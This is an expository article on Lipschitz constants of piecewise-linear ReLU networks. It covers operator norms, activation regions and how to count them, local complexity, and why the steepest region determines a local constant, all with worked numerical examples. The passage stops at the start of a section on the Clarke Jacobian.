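# Local Lipschitz bounds for piecewise-linear neural networks: region by region and layer by layer

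## Networks, norms and Lipschitz constants

A feedforward neural network is a function that turns a list of input numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, into a list of output numbers by passing them through a sequence of layers. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the constant is 5, then moving the input by a distance of 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.05, wherever the input lies. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU. Their graphs consist of flat pieces that meet along straight edges, so researchers can study the constant piece by piece.

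### Layers and networks

An affine map sends an input vector x to Wx + b, where W is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. In one dimension, the affine maps are the functions whose graphs are straight lines. The entries of W are called weights and those of b are called biases, and training adjusts both. Composing two affine maps only gives another affine map, since W_2(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2W_1)x + (W_2b_1 + b_2), so networks apply a nonlinear activation function between them. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each coordinate, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

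A hidden layer is an affine map followed by ReLU. Each coordinate of its output belongs to one neuron, which is on if the number entering its ReLU is positive and off otherwise. A network f with L hidden layers computes

h_0 = x,

h_l = ReLU(W_l h_(l−1) + b_l) for l = 1, ..., L,

f(x) = W_(L+1) h_L + b_(L+1).

The last step has no ReLU. The depth L is the number of hidden layers, and the width N is the number of neurons in each. With d inputs, W_1 is N by d, and the matrices between hidden layers are N by N. A network with L hidden layers thus has L + 1 weight matrices. Many authors also count the output layer and would call the same network (L + 1)-layered, but depth here always means the number of hidden layers, whichever convention a source follows.

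### The Lipschitz constant

Take any two different inputs x and y, and divide the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that no such ratio exceeds:

Lip(f) = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs x ≠ y in the chosen set of inputs.

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a vector, and "sup" (supremum) for the least upper bound.

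For f(x) = 3x + 1, every pair of distinct inputs gives the ratio 3, so the constant is 3. The absolute value |x| has constant 1, despite its corner at zero. ReLU also has constant 1, because it preserves the distance between two positive numbers, sends all negative numbers to zero, and moves a positive and a negative number closer together. The square root has no finite constant on the interval from 0 to 1, because its graph becomes vertical at zero. The constant depends on the set of inputs as well as the function. For x², the ratio is |x + y|, which is unbounded on the whole line, but on the interval from −2 to 2 the constant is 4.

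For a differentiable function on an interval, the Lipschitz constant is the least upper bound on the absolute value of its slope. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so its constant is 1/4. In their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) found earlier papers that gave the constant as 1 for both the sigmoid and softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. They derived 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) established the softmax value in a family of norms. A value of 1 is still a valid upper bound for both functions, but it is four times too large for the sigmoid, and such errors multiply when functions are composed.

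### Operator norms

With several inputs, steepness depends on direction. The operator norm of a matrix A is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector:

‖A‖ = max ‖Av‖ / ‖v‖, over all v ≠ 0.

The matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) sends (1, 1) to (3, 9). This increases its Euclidean length from √2 to √90, a stretch of √45, or about 6.71. A sends (1, −1) to (3, −1), a stretch of only √5, or about 2.24. No direction is stretched more than (1, 1), because the squared stretch of a unit vector v is v·(AᵀA)v, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged, and its maximum is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. AᵀA has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), with eigenvalue 45 along (1, 1) and 5 along (1, −1). The square roots √45 and √5 are the singular values of A. The larger one is the operator norm for Euclidean length, also called the spectral norm.

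The Lipschitz constant of an affine map f(x) = Ax + b is the operator norm ‖A‖. Since f(x) − f(y) = A(x − y), and x − y ranges over all nonzero vectors as x and y range over all distinct pairs, the ratios in the definition of the Lipschitz constant are exactly those in the definition of the operator norm. The constant is also ‖A‖ on any set of inputs that contains a ball, however small, because the differences between points in the ball cover every direction. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) uses this fact to reduce the constant of an entire network to a comparison of matrix norms.

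A Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used. Three norms are in common use, each indexed by a number p: Euclidean length (p = 2), the largest absolute value among the coordinates (p = ∞) and the sum of the coordinates' absolute values (p = 1). For p = 1 and p = ∞, the operator norm is easy to compute from a matrix's entries.

| Norm on inputs and outputs | Rule for the operator norm | An input that A stretches most | Value for A |
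|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (p = 2) | largest singular value | (1, 1), sent to (3, 9) | 6.71 |
| Largest coordinate (p = ∞) | largest row sum of absolute values | (1, 1), sent to (3, 9) | 9 |
| Sum of coordinates (p = 1) | largest column sum of absolute values | (1, 0), sent to (3, 4) | 7 |

A Lipschitz constant is therefore incomplete without its norm. Inputs and outputs may also have different norms, and *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) defines the constant for any pair of norms.

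### Scalar outputs and the dual norm

When the output is a single number, the matrix of an affine map has one row, w, and f(x) = w·x + b. The Lipschitz constant is then the largest value of w·v over all vectors v of norm at most 1, which is the dual norm of w. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while the largest absolute coordinate and the sum of absolute coordinates are duals of each other. (In general, the dual of the p-norm is the p′-norm with 1/p + 1/p′ = 1.) So when input changes are measured by their largest absolute coordinate, the constant is the sum of the absolute entries of w. For w = (3, 4), the constant is 5 with the Euclidean norm on inputs, 7 with the largest-coordinate norm and 4 with the sum norm.

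The gap widens with the number of inputs. The handwritten-digit images in the MNIST dataset have 784 pixels, and a function that adds up the pixels has constant 28 in the Euclidean norm, 784 in the largest-coordinate norm and 1 in the sum norm. No one norm is right in general, but the largest-coordinate norm is particularly relevant to images. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, point out that an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small for the eye to notice. For a linear function with weights w, the shift that changes the output most moves each pixel by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The fast gradient sign method, a well-known attack on image classifiers, takes this step with the gradient of the classifier's loss in place of w.

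### The Jacobian

Near a point x, the best affine approximation to a differentiable function f has the Jacobian J(x) as its matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. For a scalar output, the Jacobian is a single row, the gradient. The operator norm of J(x) measures how steep f is at x. For a smooth function on a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the Lipschitz constant is the least upper bound on that norm over the set.

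In a ReLU network the chain rule gives the Jacobian directly. The slope of ReLU is 1 at a neuron that is on and 0 at one that is off. Write these slopes for hidden layer l along the diagonal of a matrix D_l, the mask, with zeros everywhere else. Then

J(x) = W_(L+1) D_L W_L ... D_1 W_1.

The weight matrices are the same for every input, and only the masks change. A region is a set of inputs that share all their masks. On each region the Jacobian is constant and the network is exactly affine, so the network is called piecewise affine or, more loosely, piecewise linear.

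ReLU has no slope at zero, so software has to pick a value there, and this can produce a wrong derivative. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. The software library PyTorch takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, and therefore computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. However, the inputs where the product formula can fail have zero volume, so the formula gives the true derivative at almost every input, as Dirksen and colleagues prove in detail.

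### Why the constant matters

The Lipschitz constant is used to study robustness, control and generalisation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that barely perceptible changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. They noted that a small Lipschitz bound rules such inputs out, but a large bound does not prove that they exist. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, showed that an adversary who can move each input by ε raises the expected loss by at most ε times the network's constant times the constant of the loss function. Control engineers need the constant when a network replaces a slower controller. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, proved that a linear system reaches a neighbourhood of its target state if the network's worst-case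 error is small enough, and converges to the target if the error's Lipschitz constant near the target is also small enough. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses Lipschitz continuity to certify the error of a network controller for nonlinear systems, and *Learning Neural Observer-Predictor Models for Limb-level Sampling-based Locomotion Planning* (2025) limits a ReLU network's constant during training to support a guarantee in robot locomotion. In the theory of generalisation, which studies how well trained networks perform on new data, Luo and colleagues review bounds on the gap between training error and true error that grow in proportion to the constant.

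### One number, many places

A small network shows the difficulty with a single constant. Let W_1 be the matrix A from above, let W_2 be the row (1, −1), and set all biases to zero. This network has one hidden layer with two neurons and computes f(x) = ReLU(3x_1) − ReLU(4x_1 + 5x_2), where x_1 and x_2 are the coordinates of the input.

| Input | Neurons that are on | Jacobian | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
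| (1, 1) | both | (−1, −5) | 5.10 |
| (1, −1) | first only | (3, 0) | 3 |
| (−1, 1) | second only | (−4, −5) | 6.40 |
| (−1, −1) | neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

These are all the on-off combinations, and the constant for the whole plane is the largest of the four norms, 6.40. But the output does not change around (−1, −1), so using 6.40 to judge how far an input there could safely move would be far too cautious. Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, therefore treat the whole distribution of constants over the input space as a measure of a network's complexity.

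When one function feeds another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants. ReLU contributes a factor of 1, so multiplying the operator norms of all the weight matrices gives an upper bound for the network, called the product bound. For the network here, which has one hidden layer, the bound is √2 × 6.71, or 9.49, about 1.5 times the true constant of 6.40. If every matrix had norm 2, the bound for a network with 19 hidden layers would be 2^20, over a million. Cisse and colleagues inferred from this kind of calculation that a network's constant "can grow exponentially with its depth". But the product is only an upper bound, which Loukas and colleagues describe as known to be loose. It doesn't determine how steep a deep network is around a given input, or whether adding layers makes it steeper.

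## The regions on which a network is affine

The steepness of a ReLU network near an input depends on which neurons are on at that input. An input's activation pattern records whether each hidden neuron is on or off. The inputs that share a pattern form a polyhedron, a convex, flat-sided shape that may extend to infinity.

### From a pattern to a polyhedron

Fix a pattern and write it as masks D_1, ..., D_L. For inputs with this pattern, multiplying by the mask has the same effect as ReLU, so

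h_l = D_l (W_l h_(l−1) + b_l) for l = 1, ..., L.

Each layer is now affine. Substituting each one into the next gives h_l = A_l x + c_l, where

A_l = D_l W_l A_(l−1) and c_l = D_l (W_l c_(l−1) + b_l),

starting from the identity matrix A_0 = I and c_0 = 0. The output is f(x) = W_(L+1) A_L x + W_(L+1) c_L + b_(L+1). Written out, the matrix in front of x is

J = W_(L+1) D_L W_L ... D_1 W_1,

the same product that the chain rule gave. It is the regional Jacobian, and its operator norm is the regional constant.

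The recursion also determines which inputs have the pattern. The numbers entering the ReLUs of layer l are the coordinates of

z_l(x) = W_l A_(l−1) x + W_l c_(l−1) + b_l.

An input has the pattern if this coordinate is positive for every neuron that should be on, and zero or negative for every neuron that should be off. With N neurons in each of L layers, there are LN inequalities. Each one holds on one side of a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space (in the plane, a line). The inputs that satisfy them all form a polyhedron, which is convex because it is an intersection of convex sets. The inequalities for layer l contain A_(l−1), which depends on all the earlier masks, so the inequality for a neuron in a later layer differs from one region to the next.

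The formula for J can fail at inputs where a neuron receives exactly zero, and some patterns occur only at such inputs. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the network has Lipschitz constant √2, but a pattern that occurs only on a line yields a false gradient of norm √5. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) avoids the problem by counting only patterns that occur on full-dimensional pieces of the input space. Here, "region" always means such a piece.

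### Seven regions in the plane

A network with two inputs and three neurons is small enough to work out in full. Its first hidden layer computes u = ReLU(x_1) and v = ReLU(x_2). Its second hidden layer has one neuron, which computes ReLU(u + v − 1), and the output layer returns that value unchanged. W_1 is the identity matrix, W_2 is the row (1, 1), W_3 = 1, b_2 = −1, and the other biases are zero.

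Three neurons have eight conceivable on/off patterns, and seven of them occur. The third neuron cannot be on when both first-layer neurons are off, because its input is then −1.

| First layer (u, v) | Second layer | Inputs | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | on | x_1 > 0, x_2 > 0, x_1 + x_2 > 1 | x_1 + x_2 − 1 | (1, 1) |
| on, on | off | x_1 > 0, x_2 > 0, x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
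| on, off | on | x_1 > 1, x_2 ≤ 0 | x_1 − 1 | (1, 0) |
| on, off | off | 0 < x_1 ≤ 1, x_2 ≤ 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| off, on | on | x_1 ≤ 0, x_2 > 1 | x_2 − 1 | (0, 1) |
| off, on | off | x_1 ≤ 0, 0 < x_2 ≤ 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| off, off | off | x_1 ≤ 0, x_2 ≤ 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

In the third row, for example, D_1 has diagonal (1, 0) and D_2 = 1, so the product W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 is (1, 1) with its second entry set to zero, or (1, 0). The Euclidean regional constants are √2 in the first row, 1 in the third and fifth, and 0 in the rest.

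The second-layer neuron switches where u + v = 1. Where both coordinates are positive, this is the segment of the line x_1 + x_2 = 1 between (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (1, 0) the segment meets the line x_2 = 0, where the neuron v switches. Below that line v is zero, so the condition becomes x_1 = 1 and the boundary runs straight down. At (0, 1) the segment meets the line x_1 = 0, and the boundary runs straight left from there. The neuron's boundary therefore has three straight pieces, joined end to end. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call such a set a bent hyperplane. They prove that, for almost all weights and biases, it can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

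Four of the seven regions have the same affine map, zero, so the graph has only four pieces. Hanin and Rolnick use "activation regions" for regions counted by pattern and "linear regions" for those counted by pieces of the graph, and note that much of the literature confuses the two. There are never more linear regions than activation regions, and linear regions need not be convex. For example, if the last neuron is changed to ReLU(1 − u − v), the output is zero on the three outer regions, which join into one linear region. That region contains (2, −2) and (−2, 2) but not their midpoint (0, 0), where the output is 1. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found many non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use, so a published count is hard to interpret without the definition behind it.

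Crossing a side shared by two regions switches one neuron on or off. The eight patterns can be drawn as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two patterns that differ in one neuron. The seven regions and their shared sides then form a graph, which is the cube with one corner missing. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) studies this graph for general networks and bounds its diameter, the largest number of crossings needed to get from one region to another.

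### How layers subdivide regions, and how many there can be

The first layer of the example cuts the plane into four quadrants. Within each quadrant u and v are affine, so the third neuron's input is affine too, and the neuron's boundary there is part of a straight line. The boundary cuts three of the quadrants in two and misses the fourth, where the input is always −1. This gives 4 + 3 = 7 regions.

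In deeper networks, each new layer leaves the existing boundaries in place and adds up to N new hyperplane pieces inside each existing region. *AffineLens* (2026), a method for listing regions, works layer by layer and tracks which hyperplanes cross each parent region. For two-dimensional slices of the input space, Hanin and Rolnick add neurons one at a time and evaluate each at the corners of every region. If a neuron's values at those corners differ in sign, it cuts the region.

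For a single hidden layer, the count is a classical result about hyperplanes. N hyperplanes in general position (with no accidental coincidences, such as three lines through one point) divide a d-dimensional space into

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + ... + C(N, d)

regions, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. This is 2^N if N is at most d, and about N^d/d! if N is much larger than d. Three lines in the plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, as many as the three neurons of the example made in two layers.

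For L layers of N neurons, the crude bound is 2^(LN), the number of ways to set all the neurons. Geuchen and colleagues prove a much smaller one, similar to an earlier result. If N > d + 2, the number of patterns is at most

(eN/(d+1))^(L(d+1)),

where e is about 2.718. The proof follows the subdivision. Once the earlier masks are fixed, the next layer applies N affine functions to the d original inputs. However large N is, the signs of N affine functions on a d-dimensional space can form at most (eN/(d+1))^(d+1) combinations, by a standard result called Sauer's lemma. Every existing pattern therefore splits into at most that many, and L layers multiply the factor by itself L times. The same count later enters probability bounds on the Lipschitz constant of random networks.

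The bound grows exponentially with depth, and with specially chosen weights the number of regions really can grow that way. Networks at random initialisation have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick bound the average number of regions in a cube of inputs, per unit of volume, by

(T × number of neurons)^d / d!

for networks with at least d neurons and cubes that are not too small. The number of layers does not appear. It can enter through T, which depends on how large the neurons' gradients get and on how tightly the random biases cluster. With He initialisation (random weights of variance 2/N) and random biases, the bound on the gradients depends on the ratio L/N, so T stays moderate if the network is much wider than it is deep.

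The reason is easiest to see along a line. A new region begins wherever the weighted sum entering some neuron crosses the threshold set by that neuron's bias. One neuron creates many regions only if its sum crosses the threshold repeatedly. If the bias is random, this is likely only when the sum has large swings, which require steep slopes. With moderate slopes, each neuron adds a roughly constant number of regions per unit of length. Hanin and Rolnick had already proved this one-dimensional case in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), contrary to the common intuition that each layer multiplies the number of regions.

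For a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons each (96 neurons in all), the crude bound on the number of regions is 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28, and the bound of Geuchen and colleagues is about 1.4 × 10^13. Hanin and Rolnick predicted about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions for such networks, and their networks had about that many at the start of training. Even when they trained the networks to memorise random labels, the count never rose by more than a small constant factor. Deep and shallow networks with the same number of neurons had similar counts. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that in some of the experiments the shallow ones had slightly more regions.

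The theorem applies to trained weights only if the gradients and the spread of the biases stay under control, which nothing guarantees. The evidence about training comes from experiments on small networks and on one- or two-dimensional slices of the input space. *Expressivity Saturation* (June 2026) reports that networks use fewer regions as tasks become more complex, whereas Hanin and Rolnick saw a slight rise with harder memorisation. The theorem also excludes biases that are exactly zero, as in the original He scheme, although Hanin and Rolnick argue that zero biases only reduce the count. Counting regions exactly is infeasible for large networks. Stargalla and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard and #P-hard even with one hidden layer, where #P-hard means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

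### Other piecewise linear layers

The same scheme covers other layers if other matrices replace the 0/1 masks. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small slope, such as 0.1, instead of replacing them with zero. Each diagonal entry of its mask is then 1 or 0.1, and the inequalities keep the same form. With leaky ReLU, the three-neuron example has the same seven patterns, but each region now has a different gradient. The region where all three neurons are off, for instance, has gradient (0.01, 0.01).

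An activation function may have several kinks. One that clips its input to the range from −1 to 1 has two kinks and three states, with slopes 0, 1 and 0. *Exact signal recovery from generative priors with sigmoid output activation* (2026) counts one hyperplane for each kink of each neuron. Regions remain convex because each neuron confines the input to a strip between two parallel hyperplanes or to one side of a hyperplane. Hanin and Rolnick prove this convexity for every piecewise linear activation of this kind.

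Max-pooling and GroupSort act on several neurons at once. Max-pooling outputs the largest number in a block. Its state is the position of the largest entry, its matrix has a row with a single 1 in that position, and its boundaries lie where two entries tie for largest. For the block (3, 7, 2), the row is (0, 1, 0). GroupSort sorts the numbers within each group. Its state is their order, so a group of k numbers has k! states. Its matrix only rearranges coordinates, so it preserves Euclidean length, whereas a ReLU mask can shorten a vector. This is one reason GroupSort is of interest for networks whose Lipschitz constant must stay below a set limit.

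Splittgerber covers all these layers with one definition. A map is piecewise linear if finitely many convex polyhedra cover its domain, their interiors do not overlap, and the map is affine on each. A composition of such maps is also piecewise linear, so a network built from them has regions with a Jacobian on each, as a ReLU network does.

### Many regions need not mean steep slopes

The inequalities that define the regions do not involve the output weights W_(L+1). Multiplying these weights by 1,000 makes the network 1,000 times steeper on every region without moving any boundaries, so the number of regions alone cannot determine the Lipschitz constant.

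Two functions of one input show how far apart the two quantities can be. The zigzag

0.01 × [ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) − ... − 2 ReLU(x − 999)]

uses 1,000 neurons and has 1,001 regions. Its slope is 0 to the left of zero and then alternates between 0.01 and −0.01, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.01. The ramp

100 ReLU(x) − 100 ReLU(x − 0.01)

has two neurons and three regions. It is flat except between 0 and 0.01, where its slope is 100. With 3 regions against 1,001, it has a constant 10,000 times as large, because the constant depends on the steepest region, however small that region is.

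The density of regions is also a poor guide to the slopes. Dividing all the biases of the zigzag by 10 fits its kinks into a tenth of the space without changing its slopes. Hanin and Rolnick prove more generally that multiplying all the biases of a ReLU network by the same positive factor only rescales the regions, so their total number stays the same, but the number in any fixed window can change greatly.

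Trained networks show a similar gap. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) compares the number of regions with a measure of how nonlinear a network is. Gamba and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier, VGG8 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and also VGG8 on the related CIFAR-100. They followed 1,024 closed paths through the input space, each linking a training image to slightly shifted copies of itself. From each point, they computed the distance to the nearest boundary ahead and jumped just past it. This finds every region longer than a tiny threshold, whereas earlier methods sampled paths at equal steps and could miss small regions. For each segment of a path, they also measured the absolute deviation, which is the area between the network's output and the straight line joining its values at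 the segment's two ends.

Across paths, the two measures were only weakly correlated, with rank correlations from −0.15 to 0.27 depending on the network and the training. When Gamba and colleagues replaced some of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, so that the networks had to fit a more irregular function, the deviation rose on nearly every path in both architectures. The number of regions rose on most paths in ResNet18 but on almost none in VGG8. In another experiment, they widened ResNet18 step by step while training on data with 20% noisy labels. The number of regions kept growing, but the deviation peaked at the width where the network first fitted all its training data, then fell as the affine maps of neighbouring regions became more similar.

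Absolute deviation measures nonlinearity rather than steepness, so even a steep straight line has zero deviation. These experiments therefore show that region counts are a poor measure of nonlinearity, but they provide less evidence about the Lipschitz constant. Later work has begun to describe regions individually. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) characterises each region by its volume, elongation and number of boundaries.

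### The density of boundaries near data

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved a theorem that connects boundaries to gradients. They use the density of boundaries instead of the number of regions. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which blurs each boundary into a band. They then take a small ball around an input x, compute the average amount of boundary inside it (length in two dimensions, area in three), and divide by the ball's volume. The limit as the ball shrinks is the boundary density at x. The local complexity, LC, is the average of this density over the data distribution.

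For a network with one neuron, a·ReLU(wx − β), the only kink is at x = β/w. The density of kinks at x is |w|ρ(wx), where ρ is the bell curve centred on β with standard deviation σ. With w = 1, β = 0 and σ = 0.1, the density at x = 0 is about 4 kinks per unit of length. The slope to the right of the kink is aw, but the density does not depend on a, so the network can be arbitrarily steep or flat at the same local complexity, as long as a is not zero.

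In deeper networks, each neuron likewise contributes at x the norm of its gradient times the noise density at its current value, but only if a path of neurons that are on connects it to the output. In the seven-region example, this condition removes the parts of the first-layer boundaries where the second-layer neuron is off, since the output is zero on both sides.

The theorem relates local complexity to total variation, TV, which Patel and Montúfar define as the average norm of the network's gradient over the data and the bias noise. With L hidden layers,

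LC ≥ L · c · TV / max C_l − ξ − B · C_grad · C_bias.

Here C_l is the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network after hidden layer l, and the maximum runs over the hidden layers. B is the average number of neurons with no open path to the output, C_grad bounds the norms of the neurons' gradients, and C_bias is the peak of the noise density. The positive numbers c and ξ depend on σ and on an adjustable cutoff.

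The proof starts by applying the chain rule at a single layer, which shows that the norm of the output's gradient is at most C_l times the sum of the gradient norms of the neurons in layer l. Averaging over the data and adding up all L layers shows that L · TV is at most max C_l times the sum of the average gradient norms of all neurons. Local complexity contains nearly the same sum, but it weights each neuron by the noise density and leaves out the disconnected ones. The two subtracted terms account for those differences.

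The theorem assumes a ReLU network with a single output, and data that have a probability density and lie in a bounded set. Patel and Montúfar also assume that two regions differing in one neuron always have different slopes, and state that this fails only for a set of parameters with zero volume. The seven-region example contradicts that statement, because four of its regions have slope zero and still do after any small change to the weights. The assumption fails when a whole layer is off, which is rare in wide networks. B is also close to zero in wide networks, and Patel and Montúfar measured it as zero in networks of reasonable width.

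The inequality gives an upper limit on the average gradient, which is small if there are few boundaries near the data and the constants C_l are not large. It is of limited use for bounding a Lipschitz constant, because applying it requires the constants of the later layers. Total variation is also an average, so it can be small even if the gradient is large in a region that few data points reach.

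In experiments on 1,000 MNIST images, Patel and Montúfar started a network from weights twice as large as He initialisation prescribes. Local complexity and total variation both dropped late in training, while the network became harder to fool with small changes to the input. With ordinary He initialisation, local complexity still fell, but total variation sometimes rose. They attribute the rise to growth in the constants C_l, which they estimated from the product of the later weight matrices, as if every neuron were on. This estimate can be too low. The two-neuron network in the previous section has gradient norm 5.10 where both neurons are on, but its Lipschitz constant is 6.40. Geuchen and colleagues show that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

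## What a local Lipschitz constant is, and why the steepest region decides it

A ReLU network has one Jacobian for each region, but robustness concerns a neighbourhood of an input, which may contain parts of many regions. If the neighbourhood is convex, the network's Lipschitz constant on it is the largest of the network's constants on the regions it meets.

### Four constants with similar names

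The Jacobian norm ‖J(x)‖ measures how steep the network is at a single input x where it is differentiable. The Jacobian is constant inside each linear region, and its norm there is the regional constant. The local Lipschitz constant is defined for a chosen set X of inputs, usually a ball or a box, as the least upper bound on ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ over pairs of distinct inputs in X. The global constant is the local constant when X is the whole input space. Enlarging X only adds pairs, so it cannot lower the constant.

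Authors use "local" in different senses. Jordan and Dimakis define the local constant on an open set, one that contains a small ball around each of its points. Loukas and colleagues use the term for the regional constant. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* defines a local constant at a single point, as the limit of the constants on shrinking balls around that point.

In mathematics, "locally Lipschitz" is a yes-or-no property. *Lipschitz properties of convex mappings* (2016) defines a function as locally Lipschitz if every point has a neighbourhood on which the function is Lipschitz. The function x² has this property on the real line, although it has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Splittgerber warns against confusing the property with the local constant, which is a number.

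The seven-region network, which computes ReLU(ReLU(x_1) + ReLU(x_2) − 1), has different local constants on different balls.

| Centre and radius of the ball | Gradients inside it | Local constant |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2), 0.1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (−2, 2), 0.5 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (2, 2), 1 | (1, 1) | √2 |
| (1, 0), 0.2 | (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) | √2 |

Each of the first three balls lies inside one region, where the network is affine, so its constant is the norm of a single gradient. For example, every input in the ball around (0.2, 0.2) has positive coordinates that add up to less than 0.55, which is too little to turn on the second-layer neuron. The ball around (1, 0) meets four regions, and its constant is the gradient norm in the steepest one.

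The constant rises in jumps as a ball grows. Around (0.2, 0.2) it stays at 0 until the radius passes 0.3√2, or about 0.42, where the ball reaches the region with gradient (1, 1) and the constant jumps to √2, its global value. The Jacobian at the centre is zero, so it does not reflect the steep region nearby.

### Cutting a segment at the boundaries

For a piecewise affine network f and a convex open set X, the theorem is

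Lip(f, X) = max ‖J_R‖, over all regions R that meet X.

The proof has two halves. To show that the constant cannot be larger than this maximum, call the maximum M and take any two inputs x and y in X. Since X is convex, the straight segment from x to y stays inside it. The segment passes through finitely many regions, whose boundaries cut it at points x = p_0, p_1, ..., p_m = y. Each piece lies in one region R_i or on its edge, so

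f(p_i) − f(p_(i−1)) = J_i (p_i − p_(i−1)),

where J_i is the Jacobian of R_i. If a piece runs along a boundary, the Jacobian of either neighbouring region will do, because the two affine maps agree there. X is open, so it contains interior points of each R_i, and no J_i has norm above M. By the triangle inequality,

‖f(y) − f(x)‖ ≤ M (‖p_1 − p_0‖ + ... + ‖p_m − p_(m−1)‖) = M ‖y − x‖.

The last step is an equality because all the pieces lie on one straight line. *Optimal Approximation – Smoothness Tradeoffs for Soft-Max Functions* (2020) uses the same cutting argument for functions on the whole space, with any pair of p-norms.

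For the other half, we choose a region that meets X and has regional constant M. The part of the region inside X contains a small ball. Two points in that ball whose difference lies along the direction the Jacobian stretches most give a ratio of exactly M, so the network attains the bound.

In the seven-region network, the output rises from 0 at (0.2, 0.2) to 3 at (2, 2), a distance of 1.8√2, or about 2.55, so the ratio of output change to distance is about 1.18. The output is flat over the first sixth of the segment and rises by √2 per unit of distance over the rest, which gives 5/6 × √2 ≈ 1.18. The ratio for two distant inputs is an average of the slopes between them, so it cannot exceed the largest of those slopes. The steepest region therefore determines the local Lipschitz constant, whether it fills half the ball or a billionth of it.

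A closed ball has the same constant as its interior because the network is continuous, so only regions with interior points in the ball affect the constant. For example, the closed ball of radius 0.3√2 around (0.2, 0.2) touches the steep region only at (0.5, 0.5), so the ball's constant is still 0.

### Why the set has to be convex

The function g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 0 for negative x, rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 afterwards. Let X consist of the two open intervals (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The gradient of g is 0 everywhere in X, so the largest regional constant is 0. But g is 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, and the distance between inputs from the two intervals can be arbitrarily close to 1, so the Lipschitz constant on X is 1. The proof fails at its first step because the segment between two such inputs leaves X and crosses the interval where g has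 slope 1.

A set in one piece can fail too, and by far more. Consider the function of two inputs

min(ReLU(x_2), max(−ReLU(x_2), 100 x_1)),

which a ReLU network can compute. It equals x_2 to the right of a thin wedge that opens upward from the origin, −x_2 to the left of it, and 0 below the horizontal axis. Inside the wedge it climbs from −x_2 to x_2 with slope 100. Remove the wedge and its edges from the plane. What is left is open and connected, and no gradient there has norm above 1. Yet two inputs at height 1, one on each side of the wedge, have outputs that differ by 2 and can lie only slightly more than 0.02 apart. The constant is 100.

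Jordan and Dimakis state a more general theorem for every Lipschitz function on an open set, without requiring the set to be convex. But their proof needs convexity. For two inputs x and y in the set, it integrates the function's rate of change along the points x + t(y − x), as t runs from 0 to 1, and bounds that rate by the steepest derivative in the set. This works only if all those points belong to the set. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, point out the omission and restate the theorem for open convex sets. The two-interval example shows that the original statement is false. Splittgerber's work on piecewise linear functions builds on the Jordan and Dimakis theorem and also omits the convexity condition.

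The gap matters little for the algorithms in these papers because their input sets are polyhedra, which are convex, as are balls and boxes. It would matter for a set such as "all realistic photographs", since the midpoint of two photographs is usually not a realistic photograph. For such a set, the largest regional constant over its convex hull (the smallest convex set containing it) is still a valid upper bound. In the two-interval example, the hull is (−1, 2), which includes the slope and gives the correct value of 1.

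### The Clarke Jacobian

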